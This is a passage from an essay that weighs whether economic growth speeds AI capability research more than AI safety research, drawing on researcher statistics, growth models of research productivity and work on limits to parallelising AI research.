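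### Events that growth does not speed up

Christiano's argument for growth also relied on some things staying slow, but these were mostly bad things. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, he argued that growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, while ageing, disease and natural disasters continue at the same pace. Wars, accidents and resource depletion speed up somewhat, but less than everything else. He concluded that growth should be good on balance as long as people are mostly trying to do good things.

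A month before the debate, Christiano (2013) had asked in *The value of prosperity* what would happen if everyone's real income rose by 1%. The main benefit he found was that processes people pay for would go faster. He granted that some harms are by-products of productive activity and would speed up with it, and that what individuals pay for is not always good for society. He therefore looked separately at industrial accidents, war and natural disasters, which are not purely by-products of things people value.

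Grace's handovers are a special case of this. A faster researcher gets further before retirement only because ageing has not sped up too. Christiano gave the example that if everything became 1% more efficient, people would get 1% more education over their lives, because they would not grow old any sooner. He described ageing and death as forces that destroy accumulated knowledge, and said growth helps those working against them.

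Yudkowsky replied that ageing, disease and natural disasters seemed only loosely connected to the very long-term future. He has a point about which side wins the race. If everyone works faster, humanity is more likely to survive until the race ends, but safety research is no more likely to win. Suppose that each year brings a 0.1% chance of a natural disaster that would end civilisation, a figure I have made up. Over a 30-year race, the chance is about 3%. If everyone works twice as fast, the race takes 15 years and the chance falls to about 1.5%.

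The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished these two kinds of danger in his book *Superintelligence*. A state risk, such as the risk from asteroids, builds up for as long as the world stays in some condition. A step risk comes from a transition, such as the arrival of very powerful AI, and does not grow because the transition takes longer to come. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post for a reading group on the book, Bostrom judged the state risks of waiting for AI to be low compared with the step risk, and this was a large part of why he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable.

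The same example can illustrate his judgement. Suppose the arrival of AI carries a 20% chance of catastrophe. Halving the wait from 30 years to 15 avoids about 1.5 percentage points of risk from natural disasters, but that benefit disappears if faster growth raises the danger from AI to a little over 21%. Because the step risk is so much larger than the state risk, a small change in the odds in the race matters as much as 15 years of exposure to asteroids and volcanoes.

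The same post gives two reasons to worry more about delay. Anyone who cares mainly about people already alive has a reason to want faster progress, because many of those people will die within the century and advanced technology might save them. Kenzi Amodei, whose disagreements with Bostrom the post summarises, also brought up the Great Filter, the idea that something must stop almost all lifeless matter from turning into a civilisation that others could see across space. If that obstacle still lies ahead of us and is not AI, waiting may be more dangerous than it looks.

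Some outside events can change whether safety or capability research finishes first, as well as how long both take. War is the clearest example in Christiano's account. He expected people who had to win a war or prevent a social collapse to make worse decisions about AI. They might run a less safe system or choose a more dangerous line of research. If growth speeds up AI more than it speeds up wars, fewer wars will break out before AI arrives, and fewer emergencies will disrupt safety research. This would help safety even if growth sped up every researcher equally. This argument holds only if growth does not itself make war more likely and war hurts safety research more than capability research.

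Other slow processes might help safety, and faster growth leaves less time for them. James Miller's genetically engineered generation is an example, because children take as long to grow up in a rich country as in a poor one. In the race at its original speed, both projects finish after thirty years, just as these people take over. At double speed, AI arrives 15 years before they take over, so safety research loses whatever extra help they would have given.

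Institutions may also adapt at their own pace. Vaniver pointed out that a world growing at 4% a year needs a very different ability to deal with change from one growing at 1%. He could imagine the shock of rapid change making people more interested in how a system can change itself and stay stable, but he could also imagine a calmer world putting more effort into preparing for the future. Yudkowsky answered that the world had already been through a great deal of such shock without developing that interest.

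## Whether growth has added researchers or work per researcher

Grace saw no obvious reason for the number of AI researchers to change much as the economy grows. The number of researchers of all kinds has grown faster than the economy. According to the latest UNESCO counts, published in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), the number of researchers worldwide grew by an average of 4.4% a year from 2015 to 2023, or about 41% in total. Research spending and its share of world output imply that the world economy grew by about 31% in those years.

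Population growth accounts for only a small part of this. The world had 1,141 researchers per million people in 2015 and 1,486 in 2023. With about eight billion people, there were roughly 12 million researchers in 2023, compared with about 9 million if the rate had stayed at its 2015 level.

The number of researchers was already growing before 2015. CONAHEC's *Report Shows Global Disparities in Where Researchers Work* summarises an earlier UNESCO report with figures up to 2013. The total in that report was 7.8 million researchers, 21% more than in 2007, or growth of about 3% a year.

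### A faster and a slower region

Grace's argument was about economies that grow without a growing population, and two large regions come close to that. The table shows how much each quantity changed from 2015 to 2023. UNESCO reports the growth in the number of researchers and in research spending. The other rows are approximations calculated from UNESCO's ratios.

| | World | Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | Europe and Northern America |
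|---|---|---|---|
| Population | +8% | +3% | +2% |
| Output | +31% | +40% | +19% |
| Output per person | +21% | +36% | +16% |
| Researchers | +41% | +56% | +26% |
| Real research spending per researcher | +4% | +8% | +7% |

Yudkowsky asked readers to compare worlds that grow at 1% and 4% a year. Output grew by about 4.3% a year in the Asian region and 2.2% in Europe and Northern America. Almost all of that growth was in output per person, as Grace assumed. But the number of researchers also rose much faster than the population in both regions, and about twice as fast in the Asian region as in Europe and Northern America. Spending per researcher, after inflation, grew by a little under 1% a year in both.

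The faster-growing region put more people into research without noticeably raising spending per researcher. Grace was right that growth mostly raised output per person, but the research workforce grew too. Christiano had conceded that a richer economy would move a few people from other jobs into AI. In research as a whole, people moving from other jobs account for most of the increase.

Spending per researcher is a poor measure of how much each researcher gets done, because a new computer may be many times faster than an old one that cost the same. The world average also combines very different places. Outside the two regions in the table, spending per researcher fell by about 11%, because the number of researchers grew faster than spending.

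Richer countries generally have more researchers per person. Destatis, the German statistical office, lists 8,736 researchers per million people in Denmark and 5,787 in Germany in 2022, and 670 in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2023. Sub-Saharan Africa has 88 per million. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *The Scientific Future Cannot Belong to the Few*, the region has 17.5% of the world's people and less than 1% of its researchers.

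Wealth alone does not determine how many researchers a country has per million people, though. Luxembourg is far richer than Greece but has slightly fewer, 4,879 against 4,927. In Australia and New Zealand, the figure fell slightly between 2015 and 2023, from 4,952 to 4,864.

### Who counts as a researcher

Some of the measured growth in headcount could be growth in work per person, because UNESCO counts full-time equivalents, which Our World in Data defines as the hours people actually spend on research and development divided by the hours people conventionally work. A lecturer who spends half of her working time on research counts as half a researcher. If better software lets a thousand such lecturers spend less time on teaching and three-quarters of their time on research, the count rises from 500 to 750, although nobody has joined the field. The gain in work per person that Grace had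 in mind would then appear in the statistics as the growth in headcount that Yudkowsky had in mind.

People spending more of their time on research is unlikely to explain most of the increase. Those who had spent 60% of their time on research would have to spend about 94% of it that way to produce the 56% rise in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. Employment figures also suggest that more people have moved into technical work. In OECD (2026) figures on the research workforce, which cover mostly rich countries, science and engineering professionals rose from 3.2% of all employment in 2017 to 3.7% in 2024. These figures count people by occupation, so they don't change when a lecturer spends more of her week on research.

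The same definition makes it hard to see how much research time scientists lose to administration. Extra teaching lowers the count of researchers, but the definition includes managing research projects. A scientist who spends more of the week managing a project and less at the bench may therefore still count as a full researcher, even though she does less of the thinking that serial work requires.

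Shorter working hours have a similar effect. If the normal week falls from 48 hours to 40, a full-time researcher still counts as one researcher but works a sixth fewer hours. Grace's drivers and coffee drinkers spend the time they save on other activities, including research, but people who take the gains from growth as leisure get more research done in a career only if their hourly output rises by more than enough to make up for the lost hours.

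UNESCO also counts master's and doctoral students who do research as researchers. If every doctorate took a year longer, there would be more researchers at any one time, but each would have a shorter career after training. The world total is also less certain than its decimal places suggest, because some countries do not report regularly. The World Bank's *Goal 9*, a guide to these indicators, explains that the regional and world totals fill the gaps with figures from other years, estimates from raw headcounts or, where there are no data, the regional average.

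OECD statistics, which draw on surveys by national statistical offices, show the same trend in mostly rich countries. In the average member country, researchers rose from 0.8% of employment in 2015 to 1.1% in 2024. Including technicians and support staff brings the total to almost 1.6%. Researchers are about two-thirds of research staff on average across the OECD and the EU, but only 42% in China. This may be why the estimate of 20 million people working in research and development is so much higher than UNESCO's 12 million researchers.

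Technicians also complicate the comparison. Switzerland has about eight technicians and support staff for every ten researchers, while Sweden has between one and two. A Swiss researcher may get more done in a year because other people do part of the work. Dividing a country's research by its number of researchers would count this help as more work per researcher. But the help comes from extra workers, who cannot shorten the serial part of a project.

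### Turning money into researchers

Economists have to start from spending to get a longer record. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, an average of 4.3% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on very rapid AI progress, uses 4.3% as the average for 1930–2015 and rounds it to 4% for its forecasts. One of its notes describes the roughly twentyfold rise as worldwide, but the estimate uses American spending and wages.

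The 4.3% is close to UNESCO's 4.4%, but the two figures measure different things. Bloom and colleagues divided spending by the average earnings of college-educated men to get what they call the effective number of researchers. This is the number of people the money could hire if it all went on wages. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year when a graduate earns $100,000 has 100 effective researchers, even if it employs only 50 people and spends the rest on equipment.

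Dividing by wages removes the gains that come from general growth in output per worker. Suppose a country spends a share s of its output Y on research, and wages make up a constant share θ of output. With L workers, each earns θY/L. The effective number of researchers is then

sY / (θY/L) = sL/θ

If every worker becomes twice as productive, research spending and wages both double, so the effective number of researchers stays the same. That number rises only if there are more workers or if the country spends a larger share of its output on research. The 23-fold increase therefore comes from these two causes and doesn't include any general gain in output per worker.

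Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the research that followed, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Dividing spending by salary gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money goes on pay, the industry employs 500 scientists in both years, but its spending on equipment and materials rises from $20,000 to $80,000 per scientist.

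This industry grew as Grace described, with the same number of scientists and four times the resources for each, yet its effective number of researchers did not change. Bloom and colleagues' data therefore cannot refute Grace's claim that growth gives each researcher more to work with. The data can only show that American research effort also grew in another way.

The wage used in the calculation also can't be used to measure a researcher's speed. Employers have to raise a mathematician's pay when other jobs start paying more, even if the mathematician proves theorems no faster. If thinking remains the slow part of research despite growth, as Grace's second exception allowed, wages may rise much faster than the speed at which researchers work through a chain of insights.

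The effective number of researchers gives less weight to less talented researchers, because they earn less, so it is not a headcount either. It could also overstate growth if the average ability of graduates fell as more people went to college, because average graduate wages would then have risen more slowly than the wage of an equally able graduate. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used output per person instead of graduate earnings. Their measure of spending for the whole economy also includes software, music, books and films, so not all of the 23-fold rise is research in the ordinary sense.

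### Whether each researcher does more

The same paper reports that research productivity in the United States has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of the economy's overall efficiency divided by the effective number of researchers. This measures results rather than work done, so the fall does not necessarily count against Grace. A chemist who tests ten times as many compounds as her predecessor but finds half as many useful ones has done more work and is less productive in this sense.

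Corn yields show how hard it is to measure work per researcher. In Clancy's example, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant from 1980 to 2008, while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year. As yields grew from around 100 bushels per acre to 150, that yearly gain fell from 1.5% to 1%. Economists who expect steady percentage growth conclude that improvements became harder to find. Others see no decline, because the gain in bushels was constant. We can't tell from either reading how much work each plant breeder did, since breeders might have worked faster on harder problems, or at the same speed on problems as hard as before.

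Counting scientific papers comes closer to measuring work per person. Clancy reports that the number of papers per author was stable during the twentieth century and has risen slightly since. The total number of papers grew enormously, mostly because the number of authors did. Economic output per person in the rich countries multiplied several times over the same century, with no comparable increase in papers per scientist.

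This supports Yudkowsky's view that growth adds researchers, but the amount of work in a paper can vary. A paper from 2000 may rest on calculations that would have taken a team of clerks in 1930 many years. If scientists had used their greater speed to put more into each paper, papers per author could have stayed flat while work per person grew a great deal. However, Clancy cites several studies that suggest recent papers contribute less than older ones.

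Clancy also considers it normal for scientists to become more productive as the economy around them advances. On his account, Bloom and colleagues documented that this gain is not enough to keep technology improving at a steady percentage rate. Grace's effect may therefore be real without shortening a project, if each new step is harder than the last.

### Longer training

Grace expected faster researchers to get further before they retire. That gain shrinks if they need longer before they can add anything new. According to Bloom and colleagues' summary, the economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting older when they got their first patent and that research teams were growing. He argued that people have to learn more and more before they can advance a field, which economists call the burden of knowledge.

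The age at first patent only approximates the age at which a scientist starts independent work, since they may contribute to other people's inventions for years beforehand. But if it has risen because training takes longer, careers have fewer productive years. The table uses the earlier example of a 40-year career that begins with ten years of learning, and shows what happens if people learn and work twice as fast but have more to learn.

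| Speed | Amount to learn | Years spent learning | Productive years | Work done, in years at the starting speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Double | Original | 5 | 35 | 70 |
| Double | Twice as much | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Double | Three times as much | 15 | 25 | 50 |

If the amount to learn doubles along with the speed, training takes as long as before and a career produces exactly twice as much. If knowledge grows faster than the speed of learning, a career's output rises by less than the increase in speed. If growth does not help people learn faster at all and training takes 25 years, the remaining 15 years at double speed yield the original 30 years of work.

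Longer training can also bring back the handovers that growth was supposed to remove. The problem with 60 years of serial work took two researchers 70 years at the original speed, and one researcher 30 years at double speed. But if training now takes 15 years, the first researcher has only 25 productive years and completes five-sixths of the work. A successor who starts learning then needs 15 years to catch up and five to finish. The total is 45 years, so the solution arrives only 1.6 times as fast even though researchers work twice as fast.

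People can avoid some of this training by learning a narrower part of the subject and working with others who know the rest, which is one reason to expect larger teams. Clancy notes that science is increasingly a team activity, citing a 2007 paper by Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi. If the burden of knowledge is the cause, growth makes research more parallel in a way Yudkowsky did not describe, because work that one generalist used to do takes several specialists in a richer world with more knowledge.

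Teams can grow without more people doing research at once. Suppose ten chemists each write one paper a year alone. If they start working in pairs and each contributes to two papers a year, there are still ten chemists and ten papers, but the average team is twice as large. Each problem now has two people spending half their time on it, so the total work on it is unchanged.

Teams can even help serial work, if younger members serve apprenticeships that make handovers faster. A large team may therefore be dividing up a problem, or it may be continuing a long series of steps from one generation to the next.

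### Researchers in AI

Yudkowsky and Grace were arguing about two small fields, AI capability research and AI safety research, and growth in research as a whole does not necessarily carry over to either. The official statistics divide research into six broad areas, from the natural sciences to the humanities and the arts. They have no category for AI and do not separate capability research from safety research.

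The nearest large group in employment figures is software and other information technology workers. Between 2017 and 2024, their share of employment in the average OECD country rose from 2.0% to 3.1%, while that of science and engineering professionals rose from 3.2% to 3.7%. Most information technology workers do no research, but AI companies can hire them, and the faster growth in their share suggests that technical work has shifted towards computing.

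Research on computer chips also grew faster than research as a whole, and over a longer period. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated that research effort in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. If it had grown at the 4.3% a year they found for all American research, it would have risen about sixfold. Chip research therefore seems to have grown partly by taking a larger share of the money and people available for research.

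The size of that shift depends on what counts as chip research. The narrowest industry-wide estimate in the 2017 paper, which uses patents to pick out the relevant part of each company's spending, gives an eightfold rise, and a broader one gives 26-fold. Even an eightfold rise counts against the hope that research headcounts will stay about the same during a long race. Jimrandomh had argued that money could no longer speed up chip research much because the remaining work was serial. The industry nevertheless kept adding resources for more than forty years, though the doubling rate did not increase.

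Suppose both projects in the invented race add people at the worldwide growth rate of 4.4% a year from the start, and nobody becomes faster. The finish times depend on when the serial work is done, because parallel work done later has more people to do it. If both projects do their serial work first, capability research finishes after about 19.5 years and safety research after about 24. If both do it last, capability research finishes after about 22 years and safety research after about 28. Capability research wins by four to six years.

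In the first case, more hiring could not make safety research finish first, because its serial steps alone take 20 years. If every researcher also became 2% faster each year, capability research would still finish first, but its lead would shrink to three or four years. Here Grace's kind of growth (more work per researcher) helps both projects, but it does not undo the effect of Yudkowsky's kind (more researchers).

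### Which causes which

Researchers and economic growth tend to rise together partly because research causes growth. In the equation behind the paper by Bloom and colleagues, the growth rate equals the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. On that view, a country may grow quickly because it has many researchers. If a road network for robotic cars made the country richer, it would not necessarily gain more researchers.

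Over the long run, the number of researchers has not tracked the growth rate. American research effort rose 23-fold while the economy's growth rate stayed roughly stable or declined. Yudkowsky compared worlds with different growth rates, so evidence that countries have more researchers as they get richer is not quite the evidence he needed. A world that grows at 4% a year gets rich sooner than one that grows at 1%, but the two might have the same number of researchers at the same level of wealth.

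Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and Europe and Northern America, the two regions in the table, are somewhat better evidence because they grew at different rates. But two regions are a very small sample, and governments and companies in both also chose to spend a larger share of output on research. That share rose from 2.02% to 2.42% in the Asian region and from 2.25% to 2.55% in the Western one. The extra spending could have added researchers even if both economies had grown more slowly.

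Research spending has recently followed economic growth only loosely. OECD (2026) estimates that research spending grew by 2.6% after inflation in 2024, the same as in 2023. It rose by more than 5% in Japan, where economic growth has been slow for decades, but by only 0.4% in the European Union, and it fell by 0.4% in Germany. Across the OECD, companies now account for 73% of research spending, up from 67% in 2010, so the total depends more on their expectations of profit than it did then.

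Some of Yudkowsky's conclusions depend more than others on whether growth causes the research workforce to expand. If slow growth merely tends to accompany a smaller research workforce, news of slow growth can still be good news about the race. But he also asks whether a good person should promote growth, and promoting it would harm safety research only if the extra growth itself brought more people into AI or otherwise favoured capability research.

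A field can also recruit people who are already researchers. If a thousand physicists move into AI, the number of AI researchers rises by a thousand, but the world's total does not change. Because of their existing skills, they may also need less training than new graduates. Such moves could quickly increase the number of AI researchers even in a stagnant economy, so neither side can use AI hiring alone as evidence about economic growth.

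Grace expected a stable workforce, but research as a whole has added people, even where the population has hardly grown. The burden of knowledge is one reason each project might need more of them. Her claim that growth makes individual researchers more productive could still be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that headcount has risen. Scientists have better equipment than their predecessors, but papers per author have barely risen, and longer training takes up part of each career. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about headcount, though the data do not establish that growth caused the increase or that it favoured capability research.

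Grace's picture may fit the more distant future better. The share of people who work in research cannot rise forever, and once it stops, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts population growth at about 1% a year and declining. But researchers are only 1.1% of workers in the average OECD country. If that share kept growing by 3.5% a year, roughly its recent pace, it would reach about 3% after thirty years, so a race as long as the invented one could end well before the share had to stop rising.

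## How many researchers can usefully work at once

The number of researchers worldwide grew by about 41% from 2015 to 2023, but research did not necessarily advance 41% faster. Researchers repeat one another's work, spend time coordinating, and sometimes have to wait for results that no one can speed up. New recruits may also be less able than existing researchers.

Duplication alone can waste a lot of effort. Suppose each of 100 chemists picks one of 100 compounds at random and tests it. On average they test only 63 different compounds, because some pick the same one. 200 chemists would test 87, so doubling the workforce increases the number of compounds tested by 37%. A shared list of who is testing what would let the original 100 chemists test all 100 compounds.

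Rival companies rarely have such a list, because they keep their plans secret. Bulut and Moschini (2005), in *Parallel Research, Multiple Intellectual Property Right Protection Instruments*, describe a finding from the study of patent races that competing firms choose research projects that are more similar than would be best for society.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn the system from the people who would otherwise be finishing it. A larger team also needs more coordination, since five people form ten pairs and ten people form 45.

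Whether hiring speeds up a project depends on how much work is left. Suppose five programmers have ten months of work left, and their manager hires five more. For the first month, the newcomers only learn, and the original five spend 60% of their time teaching them. After that, all ten work at full speed, and they finish after 5.8 months instead of ten. But if the original team had only one month of work left, the work would take 1.3 months with the new hires. With these numbers, hiring helps only if the original team has more than 1.6 months of work left.

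A field that hires the most able people first gets less from each later recruit. This is a different kind of loss, because average output would fall even if everyone worked alone on a separate problem.

Some steps also have to wait for others. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when a crash programme could build human-level AI, argues that money speeds up research most when researchers can see several ways around each obstacle and try them at the same time. Money helps less when researchers have to solve known problems in a fixed order. The paper adds that slow feedback limits even a very well-funded project, for example when a system has to train in real time in the physical world.

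### The standard equation

Economists usually put all these losses into a single number, λ. In a common model of growth,

growth rate of technology = α S^λ A^(−β)

S is the number of researchers, not the serial years of the race. A is the level of technology, and α is a constant for how productive research is overall. λ determines how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once, and β determines how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles technology's growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times as many researchers, because the square root of four is two.

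Economists call the loss from a λ below 1 "stepping on toes". They call the effect of β "fishing out", because people tend to find the easiest ideas first, as they might catch the easiest fish in a pond.

Paul Romer's earlier model, from 1990, had neither effect. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a summary of this debate, explains that Romer's model made the growth rate proportional to the amount of research, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1 and β to 0. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the amount of research had risen greatly without raising the growth rate. One possible explanation is a positive β, which means that each further step requires more researchers as technology advances.

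For technology to grow steadily, the rise in S must exactly offset the rise in difficulty. This happens when the growth rate of technology equals λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. This relation also makes λ hard to measure.

### Estimates of λ

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75. At that value, a hundredfold increase in research effort makes progress about 32 times as fast, and making progress ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times as many researchers. The paper takes the figure from Bloom and colleagues and describes it as an assumption; nobody measured it directly from the American data.

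We can estimate the ratio of λ to β from past growth, but not λ itself. Bloom and colleagues get a β of 3.1 for the American economy from 1930 to 2015 if they assume no stepping on toes (a λ of 1), and 2.4 if they assume a λ of 0.75. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, the first pair implies that technology grows by 1.29% a year and the second by 1.25%. The last row of the table uses the same relation to find β for a λ of 0.5.

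| λ | β that fits past growth | Effect on progress of suddenly having 100 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 100 times as fast |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 32 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 10 times as fast |

All three rows fit the slow growth of the last century about equally well, but their predictions for a sudden increase in researchers differ by a factor of ten. A case where the number of researchers changed suddenly while technology stayed at the same level would be better evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a study of German Jewish émigrés and American invention as support for the view that more researchers produce more research, but does not derive a value of λ from it.

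The same paper cites *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, by Jones and Williams, which gives some evidence that λ is above 0.5. It also cites Ekerdt and Wu (2024), which argues that about half of the apparent stepping on toes comes from a fall in the average ability of researchers as the profession has expanded. If this fall explains half the gap between 0.75 and 1, λ for equally able researchers is about 0.88, and a hundredfold increase in their number speeds up progress 56 times instead of 32. This matters for AI because all copies of a program are equally able.

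These estimates describe whole economies, and λ may differ widely between projects. In the invented race, for example, doubling the headcount makes safety research 1.2 times as fast (λ = 0.26) and capability research 1.7 times as fast (λ = 0.78). The next two doublings help less.

| Headcount | Safety research | λ for the latest doubling | Capability research | λ for the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
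| Original | 30 years | | 30 years | |
| Twice | 25 years | 0.26 | 17.5 years | 0.78 |
| Four times | 22.5 years | 0.15 | 11.3 years | 0.64 |
| Eight times | 21.3 years | 0.08 | 8.1 years | 0.47 |

A constant λ therefore describes these projects badly, as Amdahl's law implies. If we used a λ measured on a small team, we would overestimate how useful a much larger team would be.

### Several attempts at once

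The value of extra researchers also depends on how a manager uses them. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas for a new battery. Each takes a year to test and has a 10% chance of working. The laboratory can test them all at once, one at a time until one works, or in two batches of five, with the second batch tested only if the first five fail.

| Plan | Longest time | Average number of tests | Chance of success |
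|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at once | 1 year | 10 | 65% |
| Five, then five more if needed | 2 years | 8 | 65% |
| One at a time | 10 years | 6.5 | 65% |

Testing everything at once is fastest but wastes the most tests. The two-round plan saves two tests on average and takes at most one more year. Going from two rounds to ten saves only about one and a half more tests and could add another eight years.

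Researchers can also learn from the first round. If they learn enough from five failures to raise the chance that each of the other five designs works to 20%, the two-round plan succeeds 81% of the time. A laboratory that tests all ten at once loses this benefit. Work therefore becomes more serial as each result does more to improve the next attempt.

Economists have studied this choice since the 1950s. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) built a mathematical model to help apply an earlier RAND conclusion to United States Air Force research policy. RAND, the research institute where he worked on the problem, had concluded that running competing projects in the earlier and cheaper stages of development may be most efficient. A few failed sketches of an engine cost little compared with building the wrong engine. Nelson thought the case seemed clearest when the Air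 Force wanted a large technical advance.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2007) found that it is worth supporting more approaches when success would bring larger benefits and when any single approach is less likely to work. Mixing simultaneous and successive attempts gave higher profits, but going beyond two rounds made little further difference, much as in the battery example.

Scherer also considered projects where the main uncertainty is how valuable the results will be, and a few results are worth far more than the rest. For these projects, the best number of trials rises as each trial becomes cheaper. Economic growth could therefore make research more parallel without adding researchers. If computing becomes cheap, a scientist who used to choose one simulation carefully may run fifty and look at the best.

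### A ceiling set by today's tools

In the standard equation, enough researchers can always make technology advance at any speed, and choosing a lower λ doesn't change this. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. His report, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, appeared in July 2026 alongside a paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. Phil Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

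With twice the land, labour and machines, people can produce at least twice as many goods, because they can build a second copy of every farm and factory. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, since everyone can already use the first team's ideas. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

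Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose owners want to produce each robot more quickly or cheaply. No number of today's engineers with today's tools will double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably over several rounds.

The equation, however, implies that enough engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Suppose a hundred engineers would normally take ten years. With a λ of 0.75, and ignoring that improvements get harder to find, doing it in ten minutes would take about 42 million times as many engineers, or 4.2 billion people, roughly half the world's population. A smaller λ raises the number of engineers needed but never makes the task impossible.

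*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also observes that in models of this family, diminishing returns work the same way at every scale, so they cannot halt progress on their own.

Trammell adds what he calls parallelisation technology, the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at the same time. In the factory, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once instead of taking turns on the real line. The amount of useful research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the technology for dividing their work.

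The simplest way to model this is to replace S in the equation with the smaller of S and M, where M is the number of researchers that current tools can keep usefully busy. If M is 1,000, a field with 500 researchers gains from doubling its workforce, but a field with 10,000 gains nothing from hiring and would do better to raise M. Better tools, including better robots, might let people redesign the same factory much more quickly, so M is not a permanent physical limit.

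A note to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an earlier version of this idea and credits Trammell. A growing population of AI researchers might do the most parallel tasks first, leaving tasks that are harder and harder to divide. The note replaces the power S^λ with a logarithm, so each doubling of researchers adds about 0.8 percentage points to the growth rate. Multiplying researchers by ten million then raises growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, or 13-fold. With a constant λ of 0.75, the same increase would speed up progress about 180,000-fold. Both calculations leave out the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

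Even the logarithmic version has no ceiling, and it leaves out tools that could make the remaining tasks easier to divide. Trammell thinks such tools have historically improved fast enough that the shortage of researchers usually mattered more than the difficulty of dividing the work. If so, the growth in headcount since the 1930s was mostly useful, which fits Yudkowsky's picture. Trammell is concerned about a future in which the number of researchers grows far faster than it ever has.

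### Two bottlenecks in AI research

Such a future could come about if AI systems learn to do all the research that improves AI. A company could then add researchers by running more copies of a program. Trammell shows that it could not add enough chips to try every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and storing them all with today's technology would require a space too wide for light to cross in the age of the universe.

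More realistic research has two bottlenecks. The number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and the serial depth of each experiment limits how quickly it can finish. Training a model consists partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, so shortening an experiment takes a technical advance such as faster chips.

Researchers also need to coordinate their thinking. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, spread out over promising directions and combine what they find. Trammell gives agent teams, Anthropic's system for coordinating many AI agents, as an example of technology that lets more researchers work together.

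AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, so they don't need years of training, and they can share code and experiment records directly. This would remove most of the need for Grace's handovers and Brooks's month of teaching. Trammell therefore expects that switching from human to AI researchers could cause a large one-time increase in how many can work at once.

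Even a large jump may not be enough for long. Suppose it raises the ceiling a thousandfold, and the number of AI researchers then doubles every three months. They would reach the new ceiling in two and a half years if the tools improved no further. Until then the ceiling would make no difference, so whether it matters in the first few years of automated research depends on how large the jump is.

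Automation could also speed up research in ways that a limit on the useful number of researchers wouldn't directly restrict. Trammell mentions that each AI researcher may become more intelligent much faster than people can. Some growth models suggest that progress would also benefit if researchers didn't leave to found competing companies, and AI researchers presumably won't. Copies of one model currently tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But companies might eventually make AI researchers think more differently from one another than human colleagues do.

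### Three cases for an intelligence explosion

The usual argument for an intelligence explosion uses the standard equation. With a fixed stock of chips, an algorithm that needs half the computing power lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. S then rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

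Economists can test this condition with past data, because in steady growth the ratio of λ to β equals the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. If algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown, λ is larger than β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that this is probably true of AI software. It also describes two obstacles similar to Trammell's first bottleneck. Fixed computing power limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and training each new generation of models could take months.

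Trammell argues that this test is no longer enough once the useful number of researchers has a ceiling. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, his model produces no explosion either. If they have improved faster, the result depends on how quickly the ceiling rises, and he distinguishes three cases:

1. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research, the usual result holds and an explosion follows.
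2. If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still follows but takes longer.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth does not keep accelerating.

A small example shows how much the cases differ. Suppose each doubling of technology makes the next one twice as hard but lets the same chips run four times as many AI researchers. All researchers up to the ceiling are equally useful, and the initial number of researchers is exactly at the ceiling. The first doubling takes a year.

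| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of technology | Length of the first four doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold or more | 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months | 2 years |
| Threefold | 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months | Almost 3 years |
| Twofold | 12, 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 years |

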